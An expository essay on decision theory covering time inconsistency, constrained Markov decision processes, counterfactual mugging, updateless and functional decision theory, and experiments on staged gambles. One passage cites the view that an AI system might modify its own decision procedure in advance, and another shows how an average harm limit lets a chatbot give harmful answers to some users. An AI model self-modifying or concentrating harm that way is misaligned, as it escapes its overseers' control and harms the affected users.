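If a person's selves at different times are like different people, they can also fail to cooperate, as different people do. Suppose the $100 on day 100 grows by about 10% each day until day 103, and the person with a β of 0.9 can take it on any one of those days.

| Day | Available that day | Value that day of waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|
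| 100 | $100 | 99.00 |
| 101 | $110 | 108.90 |
| 102 | $121 | 119.70 |
| 103 | $133 | – |

The consistent planner sees that they would take the $121 on day 102. On day 101, they would therefore be choosing between $110 immediately and $121 the next day, and would take the $110. So on day 100, they are choosing between $100 immediately and $110 the next day, and they take the $100. On days 100 and 101, the naive chooser expects to wait for the $133, which is worth $119.70 to them on those days. On day 102, they take the $121 instead.

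On day 100, the planner takes $100, but they would rather have $121 two days later, which is worth 108.90 to them. They would still prefer the $121 on day 101, even if they counted the $100 they already had at full value, and on every day after that. But they can't get it by planning, because on day 101 they would take the $110 instead. Lotito reports that Grout found cases of this kind in 1982, where naive choice leads to a better result than sophisticated choice. Dardanoni later constructed one for choices under risk, in which the person's preferences never change.

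A defender of consistent planning can reply that each choice was the best one available given the choices that would follow, and that the remedy is a way to commit. On day 100, the planner would pay up to $8.90 to lock the money away until day 102. But without a lock, they lose $21 because of a temptation worth only about a dollar to them on any given day. This result is harder to accept for one person who can see the whole problem in advance and would prefer the same alternative on every day than it is for strangers who can't trust each other.

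## Agents with limits on expected cost

Most of the choosers discussed so far who violate sequential consistency do so because of their attitude to risk. Engineers also give machines goals that violate it, such as earning as much as possible on average while keeping average cost within a limit. Bowling and colleagues, who find sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence, give this counterexample themselves.

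### A coin toss with a cost limit

Engineers call such a problem a constrained decision process. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and looks for the policy that

maximises expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit.

Both averages cover everything that might happen from the start onward. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that the problems we want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. His examples include a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply.

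In a minimal case, an agent waits for a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing and incurs no cost. If it lands tails, the agent can either abstain or take an action that earns 10 at a cost of 2. The agent's expected cost may not exceed 1.

| Situation | Plan for tails | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Act | 5 | 1 | Yes |
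| Fair coin | Abstain | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Tails certain | Act | 10 | 2 | No |
| Tails certain | Abstain | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The agent ranks every plan within the limit above every plan that exceeds it, and ranks plans within the limit by expected reward. By this ranking, the right choice after tails is to act if the coin could have landed heads and to abstain if tails was certain. This violates sequential consistency, which requires the same preference in both cases.

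Letting the agent randomise doesn't help. If tails is certain, its best policy is to act half the time, which brings the expected cost down to 1. With the fair coin, its best policy is still to act every time it sees tails.

The agent cares only about two averages, so it isn't averse to risk in the usual sense. If it only maximised expected reward, or only minimised expected cost, it would satisfy independence. The limit causes the violation, because the zero cost of heads lets the agent incur a cost of 2 on tails and stay within the limit.

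The agent's choice after tails depends on its design. If it follows the policy it worked out at the start, it acts, like a resolute chooser. If it applies the limit of 1 afresh after the toss, it can act at most half the time. Before the toss, its expected earnings are then 2.5 instead of 5, and its expected cost is only half the limit.

### Independence and continuity

In Bowling and colleagues' own example, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, which produces four possible histories. It maximises one expected total and must keep another from falling below zero. These payoffs fit their description:

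| History | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| LR | 2 | 0 |
| RL | 4 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL. The agent prefers A because its average safety score is 0.5, while B's is below zero. Now mix each of them equally with RR. The mixture with A earns 1 on average, while the mixture with B earns 5 and meets the requirement because its average safety score is zero. The agent now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence.

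The same payoffs violate continuity. A earns 2 on average, an even chance of LR or RR earns 1, and LL breaks the safety requirement, so the agent ranks them in that order. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LL to be exactly as good as the middle gamble. But a mixture with at least a two-thirds chance of A meets the requirement and earns at least 2, which is better than the middle gamble. Any other mixture breaks the requirement, which is worse. (Bowling and colleagues use RR instead of LL here, but that must be a slip, because their independence example needs RR to meet the requirement.)

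Theorists often drop the continuity axiom to allow several objectives, as the mathematician Melvin Hausner did in 1953. Dropping continuity isn't enough to allow constrained goals, because they also violate the independence axiom.

### Charging a fixed price for cost

A designer could restore independence by having the agent maximise reward minus a fixed penalty for each unit of cost. In the coin example, the agent then acts if the penalty is below 5, whether or not tails was certain. This agent satisfies sequential consistency, but it has a different goal. If the penalty is below 5, it exceeds the original limit when tails is certain, and if the penalty is above 5, it never acts, even when the limit would have allowed it to.

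Choosing a weight on safety separately for each problem can still fail, as Szepesvári shows with an agent that starts in a left or a right state. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives 1 for reward and 1 for safety. In the left state, staying gives 0 for both, while moving right gives 1 for reward and −1 for safety. Only the first step counts, and average safety must not fall below zero.

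Let β be the chance of starting on the left, and p the chance that the agent stays there if it does. The two averages are

reward = 1 − βp,

safety = 1 − 2β + βp.

If β is at most one half, the agent can always move. If β is higher, p must be at least 2 − 1/β. Staying lowers the reward, so the best value of p is exactly 2 − 1/β.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of staying there | Average reward |
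|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 3/4 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

An agent in the left state therefore has to know how likely it was to have started in the right one.

In the row with an 80% chance, if each unit of safety has weight λ, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and average safety falls to −0.6. If λ is above 1, it always stays and earns 0.20, half of what the best policy earns. If λ is exactly 1, every choice is equally good, so the agent has no reason to stay three quarters of the time, as the best policy does. The problem is general, because an agent with a single reward of this kind always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

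Szepesvári compares the agent to someone playing rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. He proposes adjusting the penalty on cost during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent has room to spare. The penalty must change faster than the policy. In his simulation of a simple problem, the policy then settled on the right mixture. When the policy changed faster than the penalty, it kept swinging between its two extremes.

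### Haviv's example

In the coin example, an unrealised possibility permits an action that the limit would otherwise forbid. It can also rule out an action that would otherwise be allowed, as in an example from Haviv (1996), *On constrained Markov decision processes*. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the numbers.

A system has a 50% chance of entering a process that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it chooses between two other processes. In one, it earns $10 per step and spends at most 5% of its time in bad states. In the other, it earns $20 per step and spends 10% of its time in them. The expected proportion of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

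At the choice point, both options look acceptable, so the agent should take the $20. But assessed from the start, the plan to take the $20 gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent must plan to take the $10 instead. An agent that has escaped the worst process therefore has to be more careful than one that was never at risk of entering it.

This violates Bellman's principle that the rest of a best plan is still best from any point the plan leads to. Engineers rely on this principle to solve long problems by working backwards.

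### Carrying the remaining budget

Chong and colleagues rescue a version of the principle by changing the limit along the way. If h has happened, the limit becomes

(original limit − expected cost on other branches) / probability of h,

where the expected cost already takes the probabilities of those branches into account. In Haviv's example, the process that the agent escaped accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The remaining 2.5, divided by a half, give a limit of 5% at the choice point, so only the $10 option qualifies. In the coin example, the limit after tails is (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2, so the agent may act.

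*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) develops the same idea into a general method. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the limit. As each uncertainty resolves, the agent may raise the allowance in some cases and lower it in others, as long as the average change is zero. At the end, its cost must not exceed the allowance in any case. In the coin example, the allowance starts at 1 and becomes 0 on heads and 2 on tails.

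They prove that this problem has the same solutions as the original. If uncertainty at each stage is independent of the past and has finitely many possible results, the agent can solve it by working backwards. The plan then remains best at every later point, given the current state and allowance.

This repair leaves the agent's goal unchanged but has the agent remember an allowance. The allowance is an odd kind of memory because, unlike a memory of having had curry for lunch, it isn't only about the agent's actual past. The allowance of 2 after tails reflects what heads would have cost, so anyone who thinks heads should no longer matter will have the same objection to the allowance.

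Chong and colleagues give a lottery example in which carrying the budget forward leads to reckless behaviour. In Chow and Pavone's version, from *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), a person has a 10% chance of winning the lottery. After the draw, they can save or squander their money, and they want their overall risk of bankruptcy to be at most 30%.

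| After winning | After losing | Average satisfaction | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 12 | 18.5% |
| Squander | Save | 14 | 28% |
| Save | Squander | 21 | 36.5% |
| Squander | Squander | 23 | 46% |

If the agent doesn't randomise, its best plan within the limit is to save after a loss and squander the money after a win, although bankruptcy is then certain. Saving after a loss uses 18 of the 30 percentage points of bankruptcy risk that the limit allows. Dividing the other 12 by the 10% chance of winning gives a maximum bankruptcy risk of 120% after a win. Since the risk can't exceed 100%, the limit doesn't restrict what the agent does after winning.

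### Measuring risk in stages

Chow and Pavone recommend limits on risk measures that are consistent over time. These measures are calculated backwards, as in staged evaluation. The risk at each point is the immediate cost plus a one-step measure of the risk at the next point.

This prevents a kind of waste that a limit on variance can cause. Bowling and colleagues' agent that dislikes variance does something similar when it turns down a second reward to keep its total steady. In Chow and Pavone's example, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second costs 10. If the agent spends 20 in the second stage whenever the first cost nothing, the total is always 20, which meets any limit on variance. Chow and Pavone's risk measures never count a plan as less risky because it costs more in some cases and no less in any, so this waste wouldn't help the agent meet a limit on those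 measures.

Replacing variance in this way changes what the designer counts as risk, but it doesn't solve the problem in the coin example. The limit there is on an ordinary average, which is already consistent over time in Chow and Pavone's sense. Chow and Pavone recognise that a limit can make plans inconsistent even when the risk measure is consistent, so they also carry the remaining risk forward.

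They report that, with this method, the best plan in the lottery example is to save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12. But by their own figures, squandering after a win gives an average of 14 and is within the limit. So the method produces a plan the winner has no reason to revise, but it doesn't stop the winner from going bankrupt.

### Limits that hold on every path

Haviv's preferred fix is to require the limit to hold with certainty, not just in expectation. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) had already found that, for average cost over time, the two kinds of limit are equivalent in some classes of problem but lead to different best policies in many others.

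In the coin example, the action costs 2, so a limit of 1 on every path forbids it whether or not tails was certain. If the other branches can also stay within the limit, the agent's ranking of continuations no longer depends on them. This consistency comes with a drop in expected reward from 5 to 0.

In Haviv's example, no policy meets such a limit, because the agent can't avoid a 50% chance of spending 20% of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest applying limits only to what a decision can affect. The agent may then take the $20 option, which keeps it in bad states only 10% of the time. But the average from the start is now 15%, more than the designer wanted. The suggestion makes sense if 12.5% was a standard for each decision, but not if the designer can't accept more than 12.5% overall.

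*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) sets a still stricter limit, requiring accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment. Their example is a vehicle with a fuel tank. Keeping within the budget on average is not enough, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Refuelling counts as a negative cost.

An agent with this kind of limit needs to remember how much it has spent. Sequential consistency allows this, because the spending really happened. McMahan and Zhu also prove that the agent never needs to randomise. But finding the best policy is at least as hard as the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit), which no known method solves quickly in every case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that is close to the best is this hard in general. Fast methods exist when costs need only a few digits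 of precision, or when the possible costs aren't too large and the designer can tolerate slightly exceeding the budget.

### One case or many

The lottery winner's case is a strong argument that average limits are defective. A rule meant to prevent bankruptcy makes it certain for the winner, because losing was likely and would have been fairly safe. Chong and colleagues quote the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios we already know cannot happen. The winner's decision violates this requirement because it depends on what would have happened after a loss.

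The defence of average limits is that designers often have many cases in mind. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis faces its own version of the coin example. About 500 will get tails, and if they all act, the total cost is about 1,000, or 1 per taxi. When one taxi gets tails, other taxis have actually got heads, so an operator who pays for the whole fleet has good reason to count those heads.

But the operator could set a firm budget of 1,000 and let taxis act until they have spent it. This rule depends only on what has actually happened to the fleet, so it raises no problem for sequential consistency. The number of tails will usually be within about 30 of 500, and on average only about six taxis will have to abstain for lack of money. This reduces the expected reward by little more than 1%. When there are many independent cases, a limit on the average cost is therefore a convenient approximation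 to a limit on the actual total.

The approximation fails if the cases depend on each other. Suppose a single storm affects every taxi, so they all get heads or all get tails. The average limit still lets every taxi act on tails. The total is then 2,000 half the time, and the lower total that was supposed to balance it didn't occur. Szepesvári's examples differ in the same way. A robot that repeats a task thousands of times has an actual success rate, while a government can't offset a severe epidemic with a mild one that might have occurred instead.

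Even where a limit on every path is possible, it may be too restrictive. Carpentier and colleagues consider a dam whose operator sells electricity over twelve periods and must have at least a 90% chance of finishing with the reservoir at least half full. The reservoir starts half full, and rain may not come, so the operator could guarantee that level only by never letting the water fall below it. That would mean selling nothing in the first period, when the price is highest. With the 90% limit, the operator can sell water early and count on rain to replace it. But if a drought then makes the required level unreachable, this counts as one of the permitted failures under the original plan, and the limit gives the operator no reason to save the remaining water. A charge that grows with the shortfall would provide a reason and would also satisfy independence.

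Limits on average harm raise the same issue for language models. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score over all prompts at or below 1. If half the prompts lead to harmless answers that score 0, the chatbot can give answers that score 2 to the other half. The harmless answers are real, as the other taxis were, so this may be acceptable if the developer cares only about total harm. It is much harder to justify to a person who receives a harmful answer, because caution towards other users doesn't help that person.

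What the limit allows also depends on the mix of prompts in training. If the developer later offers the same chatbot to users who send only the riskier kind, its average harm score will be 2, even though it answers each prompt as before. A limit on the expected harm of each answer would prevent this, but the chatbot would have to give up any helpful answer that exceeded that limit, however harmless its other answers were.

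## When others respond to what one would have done

The mother who honours a coin toss, Machina's player and the agent with a cost limit all let an unrealised possibility affect their choices because of what they want. A person who wants only money, and values every gamble at its average payout, may have to do the same if someone else rewards people for what they would have done.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the player for $100. On heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The player learns this only after the coin has landed tails, so they could not commit to paying beforehand, and they will never meet Omega again.

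Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But now that the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and brings nothing in return.

Omega doesn't have to be very reliable for this conflict to arise. If it predicts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 beforehand and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

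A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. Only two tickets remain in a lottery, and one of them will win $10,000. While someone is out, a friend buys one for them for $100. The ticket loses, and the friend asks to be repaid. This matches Nesov's case if the friend buys tickets only for people he expects to repay him. In real life, the friendship and the prospect of similar favours are further reasons to pay, but Nesov's case excludes them.

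### An axiom on preferences and a rule for behaviour

Paying Omega may look like a violation of sequential consistency, since the player would refuse if tails had been certain. To check, we can list every combination of results, including those that Omega's rules exclude:

| On heads | On tails | Average | Possible under Omega's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $10,000 | Refuse | $5,000 | No |
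| Receive $10,000 | Pay $100 | $4,950 | Yes |
| Receive nothing | Refuse | $0 | Yes |
| Receive nothing | Pay $100 | −$50 | No |

Sequential consistency concerns pairs of gambles that differ only after tails. If the player receives $10,000 on heads either way, they prefer to refuse on tails (an expected $5,000 against $4,950). If they receive nothing on heads either way, they also prefer to refuse ($0 against −$50), as they would if tails were certain. The player ranks gambles by expected utility, so the ranking satisfies both sequential consistency and independence. But the player is actually choosing between the second and third rows, which differ on heads as well as tails, so the axiom does not apply.

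The formal setting that Bowling and colleagues use excludes such cases because the environment determines the probability of each new observation only from the history so far, not from the agent's policy. On heads, the player has not yet done anything that Omega could respond to, so the chance of receiving $10,000 would have to be the same for every policy. We could include Nesov's case by letting the environment depend on the policy too. Each policy would still produce one distribution over histories, and the agent could rank those distributions as before.

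Bowling and colleagues explain the axiom in terms of behaviour, saying that the best behaviour after a history should not depend on pasts that did not happen. That explanation would fail. For a player who wants only money, the best policy is to pay on tails if the coin is fair, but to refuse if it has tails on both sides. Unlike an axiom on preferences, a rule for behaviour has to specify which gambles the agent should compare at a given point, and which ones to compare depends on what else in the world varies with the agent's choice.

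### Expected utility maximisers who change their minds

In the 3,000 and 4,000 game, an expected utility maximiser always does what they planned, but with Omega they may not. If they hear about the game before the toss, they will want to pay on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, they will refuse if they choose by what they can still get.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *updateless decision theory* therefore describes the two most common decision theories as dynamically inconsistent in this case. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one would expect on learning one had taken it. Under both, the player refuses after tails because the player already knows how the coin landed. The theorems that connect independence with dynamic consistency do not apply here, because they assume that a choice on one branch does not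 affect what happens on another.

Free information can also harm this person. Suppose Omega lets them answer while the coin is covered, and bases the prize on that answer. They agree to pay on tails, which has an expected value of $4,950. If they see the coin first, they refuse on tails, so their expected gain is zero. They would therefore pay up to $4,950 to keep the coin covered. The earlier proof that an expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information assumed that the value of an action after one piece of news doesn't depend on what the person would do after different news.

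### Choosing the policy that was best at the start

One response is to follow whichever policy was best before the toss. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) treats the agent as a computer program and other parts of the world as programs that may run or predict it. After making an observation, the agent still considers the possibilities that the observation rules out. It looks for every place where its answer to that observation makes a difference, and picks the answer with the highest expected utility by its original probabilities. In Nesov's case, the answer "pay" costs $100 on one side of the coin and earns $10,000 on the other, so the agent pays.

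This approach is now called updateless decision theory, although agents that follow it still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent has to state the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, which are drawn without replacement. The agent says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after seeing a red ball, as someone who updates would, because that policy scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might appear.

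*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a related theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares) describes as a generalisation of Dai's. In this theory, an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrived at a similar rule, called cohesive decision theory. It values each complete strategy S at

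Σ P₀(w : S) × U₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, P₀(w : S) is the person's initial probability for w if they follow S, and U₀ is their initial utility. The person then takes whatever action the best strategy specifies for their present situation. Unlike resolute choice, this does not require them to have made a plan, so it applies to a player who first hears of Omega after the toss.

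Meacham's case for such rules begins with an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any one makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to commit, not her way of choosing. Meacham replies that if she could commit she would be in a different situation, and that leading to disaster in this one counts against a rule when other rules avoid it.

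LessWrong's entry adds that an AI system that foresaw itself refusing Omega would have a reason to modify itself beforehand, and that such modification is risky. This is a good reason to build a system that pays, but it leaves open whether a person who has already seen tails should pay.

### Choosing by present evidence

The best argument for refusing is that the player cares about money and knows the coin landed tails, so they can see that paying will leave them with less.

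Defenders of this view accept that refusers do worse on average. As Meacham reports, Gibbard and Harper answered a similar complaint by pointing out that someone good at predicting irrational behaviour can reward it. In one of their examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in one transparent box, and $1 million in another if it expects the person to take only the second. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it is rational to take both boxes, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking only the second, even though most people who take only the second leave with $1 million.

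Answering that paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average begs the question. That average gives heads a probability of one half, which the player no longer believes, and the dispute is over whether they should still use that probability. But Meacham also fairly objects to the opposite argument, since someone who says that it is only reasonable to act on one's present beliefs is assuming the standard theory.

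A symmetric version of the game makes a stronger case for paying, because it doesn't involve weighing a real loss against an unrealised gain. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay end up $9,900 richer either way. People who consider only the effects of their payment refuse and get nothing. They can still reply that Omega has already made its prediction, and that each person who pays would have been $100 richer by refusing. But it is uncomfortable to defend a way of choosing that leaves people worse off however the coin lands, when nothing else prevents them from getting the money.

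*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many people in the online rationality community take functional decision theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. More recently, Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, published in a philosophy journal, discusses both cohesive and functional decision theory as alternatives to evidential decision theory.

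### Which starting point counts

Anyone who recommends the policy that was best at the start has to say which beliefs count as the starting ones. Meacham considers using the first beliefs a person ever had, but finds it arbitrary to favour those over, say, their last ones. He prefers the beliefs the person ought to have had with no evidence, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the person's situation.

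The answer can determine whether to pay. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the player will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is p. Before knowing which, the player values a policy of paying Omega at $4,950 × (1 − p) and one of refusing at $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

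If someone can ignore No-mega because they met Omega, it is hard to see why they can't also use the fact that the coin landed tails. They could instead argue that a predictor like Omega was always much more likely than one like No-mega. That argument is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on how likely various predictors seemed before there was any evidence about them.

Nesov raises a further difficulty by supposing that the coin is deterministic. Anyone who knew enough about the toss could have worked out in advance that it would land tails, and would have given heads a probability of zero. So the expected gain of $4,950 depends on what the player did not know at the start, and a player who started out better informed would favour refusing.

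It is also unclear why an earlier point of view should have authority over a later one. Easwaran and Stern argue in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* that there is no general rational pressure for a person's beliefs to fit with their earlier beliefs, any more than for different people's beliefs to fit together, though such pressure exists in particular cases. Defenders of paying therefore need to explain why Omega's game is such a case. They have a good explanation in the symmetric version, where cooperation between the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails benefits both, but in Nesov's version only the person who sees heads benefits.

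### Independence without updating

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) suggests that the most reflectively stable agents, meaning those with the least reason to change how they decide, may be the ones that violate independence. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has argued for this kind of view. The usual arguments for independence assume that people stop caring about possibilities their observations rule out. An agent that pays Omega still cares about them, so those arguments give it no reason to accept the axiom.

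In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more. One way to be fair to both is to choose the plan that maximizes the product of their expected utilities. For illustration, suppose Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 2 to each, and California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

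| | Atlanta | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of California | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise this city | 2.2 × 8.2 = 18.0 | 2.0 × 8.4 = 16.8 |

They choose Boston if there is no chance of the California offer. If there is a good chance of it, Bob's expected utility is already high, so they plan on Atlanta in case the offer falls through. This violates independence. A dealer might hope to charge them for switching to Boston once they learn there is no offer, but they decline because they still take into account the chance Bob had of getting it.

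Garrabrant is right that this couple escapes the usual money pump, as a resolute player does. But paying Omega does not itself violate independence. The player prefers keeping $100 to paying it when that is the whole choice, and prefers paying when each option is mixed with an even chance of heads. This reversal would violate independence only if heads brought the same outcome in both mixtures, but here it brings $10,000 if the player would pay and nothing otherwise. Dai's agent can maximise expected utility, pay Omega and have no wish to change how it decides, so reflective stability does not require violating independence.

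Garrabrant accepts that updateless and functional decision theory use expected utility, but questions whether their supporters still have a good reason to use it. Dai's most general design supports this doubt because it lets an agent care about combinations of what happens in different possible worlds. An agent's preferences reduce to a probability and a utility for each world only under the extra assumption that what it wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another.

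Dai had already questioned independence on other grounds in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). The axiom makes sense when the probabilities concern the state of the world, but may fail when people are uncertain which of several observers they are. If all those observers exist, more than one of the results will happen. That is a stronger reason to reject independence than the fact that a coin might have landed differently, but it does not apply to Alice and Bob, who will live in only one city.

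Refusing to update protects the couple from the dealer, but it does not justify their preferences. These also violate sequential consistency, because Alice and Bob would choose Boston if they had been certain all along that there would be no offer. Their concern for fairness is a reasonable defence if they agreed on Atlanta while the offer was still possible, since Bob then accepted a worse city in return for a good chance of a much better one. But Garrabrant extends the example to a couple who never discussed the question until the offer had gone, and who choose Atlanta because they would have agreed on it. In that case Bob gives up Boston for a bargain he never made, and he does not get California either.

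## What people do when a gamble comes in stages

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people the 3,000 and 4,000 game, and 78% planned to take the sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reached the second stage. They had to commit before the first stage, so in effect they chose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000. When 95 people chose between those two chances as single draws, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000. With no first stage, 80% preferred the sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

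Most people therefore planned as if the first stage were absent. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect and suggested that people simplify a choice by ignoring whatever the options have in common. The experiment comes close to a direct test of sequential consistency. The share who preferred the 3,000 was almost the same whether surviving the first stage was certain or only possible. As a group, these people violated independence by violating reduction, like the player who values gambles in stages. However, the prizes were hypothetical, and economists who used real money got different results.

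### Plans, later choices and single draws

Experimenters can present the choice between the 3,000 and the gamble in four ways. A difference between any row of this table and the one above it violates one principle:

| How the choice comes | Principle violated if people choose differently from the row above |
|---|---|
| On its own, with no first stage | – |
| After surviving the first stage | Consequentialism |
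| As a plan made before the first stage | Dynamic consistency |
| As a single draw with the same final odds | Reduction |

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) compared groups of people who faced these versions for real money. They found a discrepancy only between the plan and the later choice. This violates a principle they call timing independence, which here amounts to dynamic consistency. Most theories of choice in stages assume this principle, including Machina's, but Karni and Safra's team of agents does not. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had instead departed from expected utility between the plan and the single draw.

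A third experiment contradicts both. In *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, Hopfensitz and van Winden gave students in Amsterdam €15 to divide between a safe project, which returned their money, and a risky one, which had an even chance of returning two and a half times the stake and otherwise returned nothing. In some groups, students also faced a one-in-three risk of losing everything, however they had invested. Anyone who satisfies sequential consistency, including an expected utility maximiser, would invest the same amount with or without this extra risk, if they learn whether they have escaped it before the risky project pays out. But 39 students who invested before learning whether they had escaped the extra risk put an average of 66% into the risky project, compared with 52% for 37 students who faced no extra risk.

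Hopfensitz and van Winden, however, found no violation of timing independence. An earlier experiment by Bosman and van Winden found that people invested less, not more, when the risk of losing everything came after the result of the risky project. Hopfensitz and van Winden suspect that emotions explain the conflicting results, because students' feelings differed with the timing of the risk even when their investments were similar. Another possible reason is that small changes in someone's appetite for risk affect how they divide a sum of money but may not be enough to reverse a choice between two options.

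The 40 students in an experiment by Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, bid for the right to play different versions of the same gamble. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, so students did best by bidding what the gamble was worth to them. These were the average bids:

| Available chances | Choose after the first stage | Plan beforehand | Single draw |
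|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of £4 or 24% of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% of £4 or 48% of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% of £4 or 6% of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

Students bid between 41% and 48% less when they had to plan beforehand than when they could choose later. A sophisticated player with the popular preferences would bid more to plan beforehand, since doing so protects them from their own later choice. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people don't know what they will want later, or that they like putting off decisions. The amounts are hard to trust, because students bid more than three times the £2.40 that a 6% chance of £40 pays on average.

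*When Allais meets Ulysses* (*Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, 2014) reports an experiment in which more than a quarter of participants satisfied independence but violated two of the three principles that together imply it. For example, a person might take the 3,000 both when it is offered on its own and after surviving the first stage, but plan beforehand to gamble, and yet prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 in a single draw. The plan differs from both the later choice and the single-draw choice, but the two violations cancel out, so an experimenter who asked only about single draws would take this person for an expected utility maximiser.

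### Whether an escaped risk affects the next choice

In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested consequentialism on its own. Participants in Nottingham chose between a sure £8 and an 80% chance of £14, and each made only this one choice for real money. One group faced the choice immediately. The others first had to survive a 75% risk of getting nothing, by picking squares on a screen. Some picked one of eight squares, six of which ended the game. Others picked six of eight squares one after another, and only one of the eight ended the game.

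Surviving earlier risks could plausibly make people either more or less willing to gamble. On Machina's account, survivors should gamble more often, because they still count the risk they escaped. But psychologists have found that a good mood can make people more cautious when the stakes seem serious, and people who have just been lucky may not want to take another risk. This effect should be stronger after six narrow escapes than after one.

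| Earlier risks | People who reached the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 56% |
| One | 50 | 48% |
| Six | 46 | 52% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. Of the 377 participants, only 144 reached the choice, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Compared with people who had faced no earlier risk, survivors' rate of gambling had a 95% confidence interval from about 24 percentage points lower to 11 points higher.

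However, Machina's account predicts a much larger difference. In a questionnaire afterwards, 54% of participants preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a sure £18. When both chances were cut to one fifth of their size, 88% preferred the £30. The chance of surviving the earlier risk was one quarter, which is close to one fifth, so survivors who still counted that risk should have gambled far more often than people who had faced no earlier risk. Cubitt and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices, and only four of the 144 mentioned anything that had already happened. Many of these participants therefore violated independence, but there is no sign that they did so because they cared about escaped risks.

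### Changes of plan after a win or a loss

Thierry Post and colleagues found in 2008 that contestants' willingness to take risks on the television show *Deal or No Deal* varied with how lucky they had been so far. They suggest that contestants judge each prize as a gain or a loss compared with what they expected, and that their expectations lag behind events, so someone who has just escaped a large risk would still have low expectations. But lucky and unlucky contestants also face different prizes and offers, so their choices are not a clean test of consequentialism.

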